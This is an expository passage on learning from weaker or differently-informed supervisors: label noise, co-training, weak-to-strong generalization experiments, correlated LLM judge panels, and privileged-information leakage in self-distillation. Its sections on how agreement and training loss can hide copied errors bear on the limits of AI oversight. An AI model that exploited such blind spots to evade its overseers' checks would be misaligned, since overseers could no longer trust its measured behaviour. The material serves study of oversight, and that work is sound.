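Unequal error rates move the threshold. Suppose the rules never produce a false finding but miss 40% of real ones, so that r0 = 0 and r1 = 0.4. A film with a 70% chance of pneumonia then gets an average label of 0.42, and a student using a cutoff of 0.5 calls it normal. The right cutoff for these labels is 0.3. The order of the films stays the same, however. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) prove in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that, as long as the total noise is below 1, every cutoff on clean data has a matching cutoff on noisy data, and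 the two give the same ROC curve. Dunnmon and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the area under that curve, which class-conditional noise can't lower once the student has enough data.

If r0 + r1 equals 1, the labels carry no information about the truth, and if the sum is above 1, each label is evidence for the opposite class. Setting the cutoff also requires knowing the two rates, and Blanchard and colleagues show how to estimate them from the noisy data alone. Roughly, if some films are certainly normal and others certainly abnormal, the lowest average label is r0 and the highest is 1 − r1. Their problem came from nuclear physics, where nobody can collect a pure sample of neutron pulses because the reactions that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays.

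Even harmless noise increases the number of labels needed. When r0 = r1 = 0.2, differences between films shrink to 60% of their size, so distinguishing two groups of films that are both near fifty-fifty takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). When r0 = r1 = 0.4, it takes 25 times as many.

### Why report errors can come close to this

The formula requires that, among images with the same true label, the labeler's mistakes don't depend on the image. Rules that label images from their written reports can come close to meeting this requirement, because many of their errors, like the misread abbreviation, come from the report's wording, which the image doesn't show.

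*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) trains two classifiers for web pages, one on the words on the page and the other on the words in links to it. Each classifier labels new pages for the other. Blum and Mitchell assume that either set of words is enough to classify a page, and that the two sets are independent given the class. Among course home pages, for example, the words on a page would give no clue to the words in links to it. Under this independence assumption, the page classifier's labels have class-conditional noise when used to train the link classifier.

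The guess can be very crude. Suppose 20% of pages are course home pages, 10% of all pages contain the word "handouts", and 60% of those are course home pages. A rule that marks every page with the word misses 70% of the course pages (14 of every 20) and wrongly marks 5% of the others (4 of every 80), so its two error rates add up to 0.75. Blum and Mitchell prove that a rule whose error rates add up to less than 1 can, with enough unlabeled pages, be used to train an arbitrarily accurate classifier based on the links, provided that kind of classifier can be learned under ordinary random noise.

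They also tried co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, starting with 12 labeled pages. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the link classifier's from 12.4% to 11.6%. They considered independence a fairly plausible starting point, because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But their theorem also gave them reason to doubt it, since it implies that, if independence holds, one weak clue and many unlabeled pages are enough to learn the whole task. The assumption is even less plausible for X-rays, because the radiologist writes the report while looking at the film.

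*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that Dunnmon and colleagues later adapted to hospitals. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the labeling functions err independently of one another given the true class, so it can infer their accuracies from how often they agree. It also assumes that, given the functions' votes, the student's features hold no further information about the class. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the student's error falls with the number of unlabeled examples at the same rate as it would with labeled ones, even if the set of labeling functions stays fixed.

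Co-training requires the label to be independent of the film given the truth, while data programming requires the truth to be independent of the film given the votes. The two assumptions can't both hold if the labels err in both directions and the films are informative. For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and 20% of labels are wrong at random. A patient labelled "normal" then has a 20% chance of pneumonia. But if the film alone gives a 90% chance of pneumonia, the chance is still 69% when the label is "normal". A student trained on a probability of 0.2 for each "normal" label and 0.8 for each "pneumonia" label learns 0.64 for such films instead of 0.9. It still ranks films correctly, but its confidence is too low.

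Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that training a student would bring no gain if the votes already contained everything the features reveal about the class. The objection is fair when the rules and the student read the same text, but it is weaker in the hospital, where the student has to make its prediction before a report exists.

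### When the errors follow the image

The formula fails when reports are hedged. Suppose a rule ignores phrases like "cannot exclude pneumonia". Radiologists write such phrases more often when the film is hard to read, so the rule's error rate depends on the film. Say 60% of patients with one kind of blurred film have pneumonia, but their reports hedge so often that the rule misses half of the cases. The average label for these films is 0.30. On a sharper film with a faint shadow, 40% of patients have pneumonia, but the reports are plain and the rule misses only a tenth of the cases, so the average label is higher, at 0.36.

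The student now ranks the sharper film above the blurred one, although the blurred one is more likely to show pneumonia. Changing the cutoff can't fix this, and more reports from the same radiologists would repeat the error. If the rule counts hedged phrases as positive instead, it marks too many healthy patients with blurred films as sick. A radiologist who hedges out of habit does much less harm, as long as the habit doesn't depend on the film.

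### Slips and blind spots

When the student sees everything a less-informed supervisor sees, all the supervisor's errors except random slips depend on something the student can see. In the running example, the supervisor sees only X and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A check against the truth would find errors in 20% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative cases. Class-conditional noise at these rates, r0 = r1 = 0.2, does no harm to decisions. But here the supervisor is always right where Z is 0 and always wrong where Z is 1, so both error rates are 1 in the second group. The overall error rates can't distinguish this blind spot from harmless noise because they average over the two groups.

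Now add random slips, so that either supervisor flips 10% of its labels by accident.

| | Supervisor sees X and Z, student sees X | Supervisor sees X, student sees X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate | 10% | 26% |
| Average label where X = 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average label where X = 1 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Student's error rate | 20% | 20% |

The slips move the first student's averages from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.26 and 0.74, which changes none of its decisions. The less-informed supervisor is wrong in 26% of cases (18% where Z is 1 and it doesn't slip, and 8% where Z is 0 and it does). Its student is wrong in only 20%, because the slips average out, so it is more accurate than its supervisor without having learned anything about Z.

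More data makes a student more likely to copy the remaining error. For each combination of X and Z, a student might predict the label it has seen most often. When X is 0 and Z is 1, the true label is 1, but the supervisor gives that label only when it slips. The student's chance of being right in this case falls from 10% after one such example to about 0.03% after eleven.

### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

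Burns and colleagues tested how much of a weaker model's error a stronger one would copy. They worked with GPT-4 and smaller models of the same family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For comparison with the student, they also trained the same large model on correct answers, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. They summarized the result as the performance gap recovered:

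PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In one image experiment, an old network with 56.6% accuracy labeled photographs to train a modern one. The student reached 64.2% accuracy, against a ceiling of 74.9%. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the old network's accuracy and the ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%.

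On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. In reward modeling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This was the least encouraging result for oversight, because developers use reward models to train assistants.

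A positive PGR doesn't show that a student has overcome a blind spot. In the running example with slips, the supervisor's accuracy is 74%, the student's is 80% and the ceiling is 100%, which gives a PGR of 23% even though the student ignores Z. To tell whether a student has overcome a blind spot, we have to check which errors it shares with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did.

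The copying also grew during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels. As an alternative, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary training. The method relies on the student already leaning towards the right answer from pretraining, because a student that had learned nothing about Z would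 only become more confident in X.

Burns and colleagues also ran controlled tests comparing copied errors with random ones. They took the internal features that a language model computes for science questions, and let the supervisor use only the first few while the student used them all. In this setup, which is close to nested views, the student barely improved on its supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, as it does in the running example with slips.

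Another test made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's label to each prompt. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

That test bears on the main warning from Burns and colleagues, that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Nobody had trained the large models in these experiments to imitate small ones, so the small models' mistakes may have been unusually hard for them to copy. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would answer, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues add that the language tasks had probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, so the students had a source of knowledge besides their supervisor. The image experiment reduces this worry, since the modern network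 had never seen labels in pretraining.

### What decides whether a student copies

Later theory largely supports these findings. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out that standard noise models don't describe a weaker model's mistakes well, because those mistakes aren't random. In their account, a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it can't reproduce them without making additional errors elsewhere.

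Their example is a pair of rules that mark a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words. It then reproduces the rules exactly and can only guess when a review contains neither word. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences treats reviews with similar meanings alike. To copy a wrong label on one review, it would have to mislabel many similar reviews that the rules labeled correctly.

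The formal condition, called expansion, is that mislabeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors. More precisely, the neighbors of any sufficiently large share of the mislabeled cases must include more than c times that share of the correctly labeled ones, for some constant c. A student that usually gives neighbors the same answer then can't repeat many of the mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan show that one can check expansion on a finite sample, and their experiments, though limited in scope, suggest that it holds in practice. It fails in the running example. Cases that differ from a mislabeled case only in X are mislabeled too, and those that differ only in Z have the opposite true answer, so a preference for giving neighbors the same answer pushes the student toward wrong answers.

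Ordinary training also limits how much the student can improve on its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error can fall below the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces that disagreement, so the more closely the student fits them, the less it can improve. A similar bound applies to calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. As the disagreement shrinks to zero, the student's calibration error approaches the supervisor's, so a student that closely fits an overconfident supervisor's labels will be overconfident too.

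*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, training on biased weak labels gives an estimate that doesn't converge to the truth, even with unlimited data. Adding data from another biased source generally doesn't fix this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* reproduces in theory the rise and fall in student performance that Burns and colleagues saw. With abundant data, the student corrects some labels early in training but can lose that gain if training continues.

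A different loss function can reduce the copying. The usual loss penalizes a student most for giving a low probability to an answer that the supervisor rates as likely, so the student learns to cover every answer the supervisor rates as possible. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues reversed the roles of the two models in the loss, so that the student concentrates on the answers the supervisor is confident about. In most of their experiments this produced better students, and it also held up better when they added noise to the labels. The reversed loss can't help where a supervisor is confidently wrong, as the one that sees only X is whenever Z is 1. If the student is able to match its supervisor exactly, both losses lead to the same perfect copy.

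### Supervisors who share a blind spot

Asking several supervisors instead of one doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose five people each see only X and each slips independently in 10% of cases, so that each is right 74% of the time. When they all agree, they are right only 80% of the time, because they go wrong together whenever Z is 1. If all their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right 99.5% of the time.

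Their agreement also makes them look more accurate than they are. Any two of them give the same label in 82% of cases. If their errors are assumed to be independent, the accuracy a that would produce this much agreement satisfies a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82, which gives a = 0.9. But 0.9 is how often each person's label matches X, not how often it matches the truth, Y. The labels would look exactly the same if Y equaled X and the five people really were 90% accurate.

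Better-informed supervisors have the same problem if they all rely on one source. When a radiologist leaves an enlarged heart out of a report, all twenty labeling functions that read the report miss it. Ratner and colleagues let users specify which functions resemble or correct one another, so that the model doesn't count the same evidence twice, but this can't recover a finding that the report omits.

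Panels of language models, which developers often use to grade other models, show how common shared errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

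effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were right in 90.9% of cases. The established weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the judges' disagreement with the human majority may reflect questions on which people are divided, but grouping the questions by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap.

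More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing leading models from different companies did not help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

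Small open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading models, but they also made more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to a panel of six leading models, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

The average correlation between judges can also mislead. If a smaller group of judges shares a weakness, the correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find the shared mistakes and choose how to combine the votes. Any measurement of shared error needs something like these examples, because without the true answers, an error that all the judges share looks the same as a correct consensus.

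### The same unlabeled data, opposite decisions

Li and Cai prove that this ignorance can matter for decisions, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Their construction uses three independent coin flips, here called a, b and c, each +1 or −1. Two supervisors label every case as follows:

- Supervisor 1: 2a + b + c
- Supervisor 2: −2a + b − c

The student can represent combinations of a and b but not c, so it learns 2a + b from the first supervisor and −2a + b from the second. The truth is either a/2 + c or its negative, −a/2 − c. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in either case.

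The average squared error is the sum of the squares of the coefficients that remain after subtracting the truth. In the first world, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5a + b, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5a + b − c, which gives an error of 4.25.

| Squared error | Truth is a/2 + c | Truth is −a/2 − c |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
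| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Someone who has only supervisor 1 must choose between using its answers directly and training a student on them. The student is worse than its supervisor by 1 in the first world and better by 3 in the second. The unlabeled data are the same in both worlds, so any method that relies on them must make the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them.

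Mixing the supervisors doesn't avoid the problem. If supervisor 1 gets weight w and supervisor 2 gets 1 − w, the student learns (4w − 2)a + b. Its error is (4w − 2.5)² + 2 in the first world and (4w − 1.5)² + 2 in the second. The best w is 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. In either world, the best w gives an error of 2, and the other world's best w gives 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower error without correct labels.

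The difference between two supervisors' labels is the difference between their errors, so any error they share cancels out. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves every label unchanged. An assumption about how the supervisors err, such as independence, can narrow the possibilities, but the unlabeled data can't confirm it. In this construction, one correct label is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the two candidate truths have opposite signs in every case.

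## What an error floor, or agreement with the supervisor, tells you

Correct labels are scarce, so people who train a student often have to rely on how closely it fits the supervisor's labels and how often it agrees with new ones. Both measures are easy to misread. A poor fit may be the best that any student can achieve if the supervisor sees more than the student does. When the supervisor sees less, a perfect fit may mean that the student has copied all of the supervisor's mistakes.

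### The floor in bits

The cross-entropy loss on each case is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the student gave to the label that appeared. One bit is the information in a fair coin flip. In the running example, the student that sees only X does best by giving the more likely label a probability of 0.8. Its loss is then 0.32 bits in the 80% of cases where that label appears and 2.32 bits in the other 20%, an average of 0.72 bits. More training can't lower this average on new cases.

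Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, and Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, derive the general form of this floor. Let V be what the student sees and R the supervisor's private information. The supervisor gives answer A the probability T(A | V, R), and the student gives it S(A | V). Let T̄(A | V) be the average of T over the private information that could go with V. Then

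log(T / S) = log(T / T̄) + log(T̄ / S)

The training loss is the average of the left side over the supervisor's answers, a quantity called the KL divergence. The average of the first term on the right is the conditional mutual information I(A; R | V), which is the number of bits that R reveals about the supervisor's answer to someone who already knows V. The second term doesn't contain R, so its average is simply the divergence between T̄ and S:

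average loss = I(A; R | V) + KL(T̄ ‖ S)

Only the last term depends on the student, and it is zero when S = T̄. The best student therefore gives the supervisor's average answer, as it does under squared error, and its loss is still I(A; R | V). In the running example, X and Z together determine the label, so the floor is the full 0.72 bits.

The floor measures how much the private information changes the supervisor's answers, not how good the student is. In the fever example, the floor is 0.83 bits if the doctor labels films with the true diagnoses, but only 0.36 bits if the labels are probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student learns the same prediction, 0.26, in both cases.

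The floor disappears if the supervisor's private information makes no difference to its answer once the student's view is fixed. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives this condition for agents that learn from a better-informed controller. The smallest possible loss is positive whenever the controller acts differently in two situations that both sometimes occur and look the same to the student. *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) reports that private information does make a difference when the supervisor is a language model that can see a worked solution. Swapping one valid solution for another could substantially change the supervisor's predictions for the same problem and partial attempt. Students learned more when they trained on predictions averaged over many partial solutions, which is roughly T̄.

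A supervisor who sees less than the student has no private information, so the student can match every label and the floor on its training loss is zero. In the running example, a student that matches every label is still wrong in 20% of cases, and the training loss doesn't show it. The student sees enough to answer perfectly, but the error is irreducible as long as the labels come from this supervisor. When the supervisor sees more, the error is irreducible because of what the student can't see, and it shows up in the training loss.

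### Four measurements in each direction

The table gives four measurements for the student that best fits its labels. Where there are two figures, the second applies when the supervisor also flips 10% of its labels by accident.

| Measurement | Supervisor sees X and Z, student sees X | Supervisor sees X, student sees X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training loss | 0.72 bits; 0.83 with slips | 0 bits; 0.47 with slips |
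| Agreement with new labels | 80%; 74% with slips | 100%; 90% with slips |
| Calibration against those labels | Perfect | Perfect |
| Accuracy against the truth | 80% | 80% |

A positive training loss doesn't prove that the supervisor knows something extra, because slips also raise it. With slips, the 0.83 bits in the first column consist of 0.36 bits from Z and 0.47 from slips, while the 0.47 bits in the second column come from slips alone. Having the supervisor label some cases twice can separate the two, because independent slips will differ between rounds while the effect of Z stays the same.

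Agreement with the supervisor is a good guide to a student's accuracy only if the labels are good. When a better-informed supervisor makes no mistakes, agreement on new cases equals accuracy. When the supervisor is less informed and also makes slips, the student that copies X agrees with 90% of new labels. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with only 74%, because that is how often the supervisor is right. Choosing the student with the highest agreement would therefore favor the one that copies X over the one that is always right.

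Low agreement is no better as a sign of quality. Imagine a careless student that answers X but makes a random mistake in 20% of cases. It also agrees with 74% of the labels, yet it is right only 68% of the time. For yes-or-no questions,

student's accuracy = 1 + agreement − supervisor's accuracy − 2 × (share of cases that both get wrong)

The perfect student and the careless one differ only in the last term. The share of cases that student and supervisor both get wrong is 0% for the perfect student and 16% for the careless one.

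A single disagreement is ambiguous too. The student may be right about a case in the supervisor's blind spot, the student may be wrong, or the supervisor may have slipped. The copier disagrees only when the supervisor slips, which happens in 10 of every 100 cases. The copier is right in 8 of those 10 and wrong in the other 2, where the supervisor's slip happens to produce the true answer.

In both columns, the student is perfectly calibrated against its supervisor's labels, because it predicts the average label for what it sees. When the better-informed supervisor makes no slips, its student is also perfectly calibrated against the truth. When that student outputs 0.8, it is right 80% of the time, which is the best it can do with what it sees. The less-informed supervisor's student outputs 0 or 1 and is wrong in a fifth of cases, which a check against true answers would quickly reveal.

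A more careful supervisor makes the problem harder to find. Suppose the supervisor sees only X and labels each case with an honest probability of being positive, either 0.2 or 0.8. The student learns to give the same probabilities and passes a calibration test even against the true answers, since 80% of the cases it rates at 0.8 are positive. But the student also sees Z, and X and Z together determine the answer. Among the cases it rates at 0.8, those with Z = 0 are all positive and those with Z = 1 are all negative. The student repeats the supervisor's uncertainty, so a user would think a case is doubtful even though the student's inputs determine the answer.

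Confidence can still help to show whether the supervisor sees more or less than the student. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni prove that the best student of a better-informed supervisor is, on average, at least as uncertain as that supervisor. If a student of such a supervisor is just as confident as the supervisor on new cases, either the supervisor's private information doesn't matter for those cases or the student is overconfident. When the supervisor sees less, a student that copies it will be equally confident.

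### Pushing the loss below the floor

A student can get below the floor on its training cases, though not on new ones. Suppose every film in the first column also has its own pattern of dust specks. A large network can memorize which pattern goes with which label and bring its training loss from 0.72 bits to almost zero, but the specks don't help it predict the labels of new films. If it gives each new film the label of a memorized film with the same X, with 99% confidence, it is right 68% of the time instead of 80%, and its loss on new films is about 2.1 bits.

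Yang and colleagues describe a similar risk in on-policy self-distillation, where one language model plays both roles. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explain the method:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also receives a worked solution. At every point in the attempt, it gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one).
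3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The teacher has more information than the student but no more ability, so this is an unusually clean case of a better-informed supervisor.

The floor doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it adds nothing to the average update. But each actual update uses only a few problems, each with one solution, and includes a push towards whatever those solutions make likely. Early in training, the shared pull towards T̄ is much stronger than these pushes. As the student approaches T̄, that pull fades while the pushes remain. Yang and colleagues argue that the pushes then accumulate and the student starts to encode accidental links between training problems and their hidden solutions. They call this leakage of privileged information.

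In the experiments, leaks became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. One trained model wrote "the reference solution uses 9 values", although it had no reference solution. Leaks also increased when the student learned only the teacher's most likely token, or only from the token to which the student itself gave the highest probability. Accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and then settled near its starting level, but it fell steadily when the teacher was a separate model with the same inputs as the student.

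On five benchmarks that combine images and text, the untrained model averaged 51.49%, the self-distilled model 52.49%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers 53.86%. Yang and colleagues' method reached 56.18%. It chooses whether to reinforce an attempt based on whether the final answer is correct, and uses the informed teacher only to set how much credit each token gets.

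Other papers report similar declines. In *CEPO* (2026), self-distillation and a closely related method scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to improve a model on which reinforcement learning had stalled. Self-distillation peaked at 64.1%, higher than the other existing methods tested, but its performance fell quickly with further training.

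The decline is easier to establish than its cause. If a teacher writes "the reference solution" regardless of what the solution contains, the phrase is part of the average teacher, T̄, and a student could learn it without memorizing any hidden answers. Memorization should also push the training loss below the floor, but Yang and colleagues saw the divergence level off instead.

Wu and colleagues also measure leakage partly by counting telltale phrases. They had an informed model attempt 197 problems that the student had failed 64 times each. When they restricted it to tokens that the uninformed student gave more than a 2% chance, the count fell from 25.44 phrases per attempt to 0.02, but the share of correct attempts also fell, from 68.6% to 5.7%. On these problems, most of the informed model's success depended on steps that the student would rarely take.

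*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that students retain traces of individual training examples. Only the teacher saw the solutions during training. An attacker who knew a problem and its solution then tried to tell whether the pair had been used to train the student. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the attack had an average ROC-AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing. This doesn't show that an attacker could recover a hidden solution, since some of the trace may come from the problem itself.

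### Is the hidden information to blame?

The hidden solution can't be the only cause of the decline, because students also declined when their teacher saw no solution. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained students with and without a solution shown to the teacher. In SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, students whose teacher saw a full solution were 2 points ahead of those whose teacher saw none after 50 steps. By step 100, both groups had fallen below the untrained model, and the group whose teacher saw no solution had fallen further.

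The teacher's access to the correct solution may not be the main source of the early gains either. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave some teachers the solution to a different problem. The untrained model averaged 35.6% on four mathematics benchmarks. Students averaged 59.5% when their teacher had the correct solution and 67.6% when it had the solution to a different problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar swap but prompts the teacher not to treat the other problem's solution as a hint.

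In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trace the largest gains to another advantage that the teacher often has, using thinking mode when the student does not. In this mode, the Qwen3 models they tested write out long reasoning before they answer. When only the teacher used it, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers also saw solutions, by 15.21 points at the middle model size and 8.60 points at the largest. There was no clear difference at the smallest size.

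Qiu and Agarwal also found that a hidden solution increased the divergence between teacher and student in all 12 settings they measured. But the largest accuracy gains came from training on the type of attempt where this increase was smaller, so a large divergence doesn't mean the student has more to learn.

A large divergence doesn't show that private information is responsible, either. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) accepts the leakage account and treats strong disagreement at a token as a sign that the hidden solution is distorting the teacher's prediction. At such tokens, its method moves the training target back towards the student's own prediction. But when Hossain, Kousar and Tourni broke down the divergence for a small model, they attributed 55% of it to the thinking-mode prompt, 15% to the text introducing the solution, and only 30% to the solution's content. Some of the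 divergence is also stylistic. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that the divergence was about three times as large on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" as on numbers and symbols.

Hidden information still seems to matter on attempts that are going wrong. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni cut off students' attempts partway and let the model continue them. When the original attempt had failed, the small model reached the right answer 77% of the time when shown the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. Training only on attempts with correct final answers, where the teacher's private information makes little difference, improved accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes. The gain from ordinary self-distillation, by contrast, shrank from 3.05 points at the smallest size to 0.14 at the largest.

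The derivation of the floor is sound, but whether the floor explains the observed decline is still disputed. Robert and Qader point out that reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds, even without a teacher. They add that many of the benchmarks are small. A typical mathematics competition has 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by more than 3 percentage points.

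### Relabeling with both views

Because views often aren't nested, a student can lack some of its supervisor's information and copy its blind spots at the same time. A small relabeled sample can separate these problems:

1. Draw new cases at random, including cases where the student and supervisor agree. If a less-informed supervisor makes no slips, all the copied errors are in those agreements.
2. Give the relabelers everything that either party sees, such as the film and the report, or the log and the full state of the computer. Don't show them the earlier labels.
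3. Compare the supervisor's labels and the student's answers with the new labels, and count the cases where both are wrong.
4. Check whether anything in the student's view predicts its errors, for example by fitting a simple model to the new labels.

| Result in the running example, without slips | Supervisor sees X and Z, student sees X | Supervisor sees X, student sees X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong | 0% | 20% |
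| Student wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 20% |
| Student's inputs predict its errors | No | Yes, errors occur exactly when Z = 1 |

In the first column, the student needs more inputs, and better labels won't help. In the second, it already has the inputs but needs labels that reflect them. Relabeling 200 cases is enough to tell these two patterns apart, since an estimated error rate of 20% then has a margin of about 5.5 points either way.

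Such a sample could also help explain why the labels taken from chest X-ray reports missed so many enlarged hearts. A reader with the film, the report and the patient's earlier films could judge which omissions were mistakes and which concerned an old finding. But relabeling works only if the relabelers can use what they are given, and it is doubtful that they could use a million lines of code from an AI assistant.

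## Imitating a teacher who knows more, or less, than the student

So far, each label has answered a single question. A supervisor can also demonstrate a whole task, such as parking a car or working through a proof. Imitation learning trains the student to take the action the supervisor took at each step. Researchers in this field usually call the supervisor a teacher or an expert, and a rule for choosing actions a policy.

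Averaging does no harm when the student only has to predict. In the fever example, 0.26 is the best probability of pneumonia anyone can give from the film alone. But when the student has to act, the average of several good actions can be a bad one. If the teacher goes left in half of the cases that look alike to the student and right in the other half, the student learns to choose between them at random. It chooses at random again at the next step, and these choices soon take it into situations the teacher never encountered.

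### The lighthouse

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a walker on a line of squares numbered from −N to N. The walker starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only i squares to either side but remembers what it has seen. A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until that end came into view, and turn back if the goal wasn't there.

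The imitating student never learns to do this. Until it has seen an end, the goal is as likely to be on the left as on the right, so the student learns the average of the teacher's actions, which is left half the time and right half the time. It wanders at random until an end comes into view, then walks straight to the goal. The same averaging happens with single labels. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap.

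The number of extra steps the imitator takes grows quickly with distance. A random walker needs m² steps on average to get m squares from its start, so the imitator takes an average of (N − i)² steps to see an end, while the searcher takes N − i. Both then need N more steps on average, because the goal is i squares ahead half the time and 2N − i squares back the other half. With N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher takes 10 steps on average, the searcher 19 and the imitator 91. With N = 100, they take 100, 199 and 9,901.

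These figures assume, as Weihs and colleagues do, that training covers all positions and histories equally. A student that trains only on the teacher's own walks, and remembers its moves, fails differently. In those walks, the teacher never changes direction, so the student treats its own first step, a coin flip, as evidence of where the goal is. It keeps walking that way to the end. Half the time the goal isn't there, and no demonstration shows what to do next. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lists such "causal delusions" among the known effects of variables hidden from the student.

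Weihs and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional version, training 25 students for each combination of how far the student and the teacher could see. Students did nearly as well as their view allowed when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the teachers who saw farthest weren't always the most harmful.

### What an informed teacher never demonstrates

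The walker's teacher has no need to search, so it never does. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot only has a camera. When it is unsure, it should turn the fruit around to look at the other side, but people never demonstrate this.

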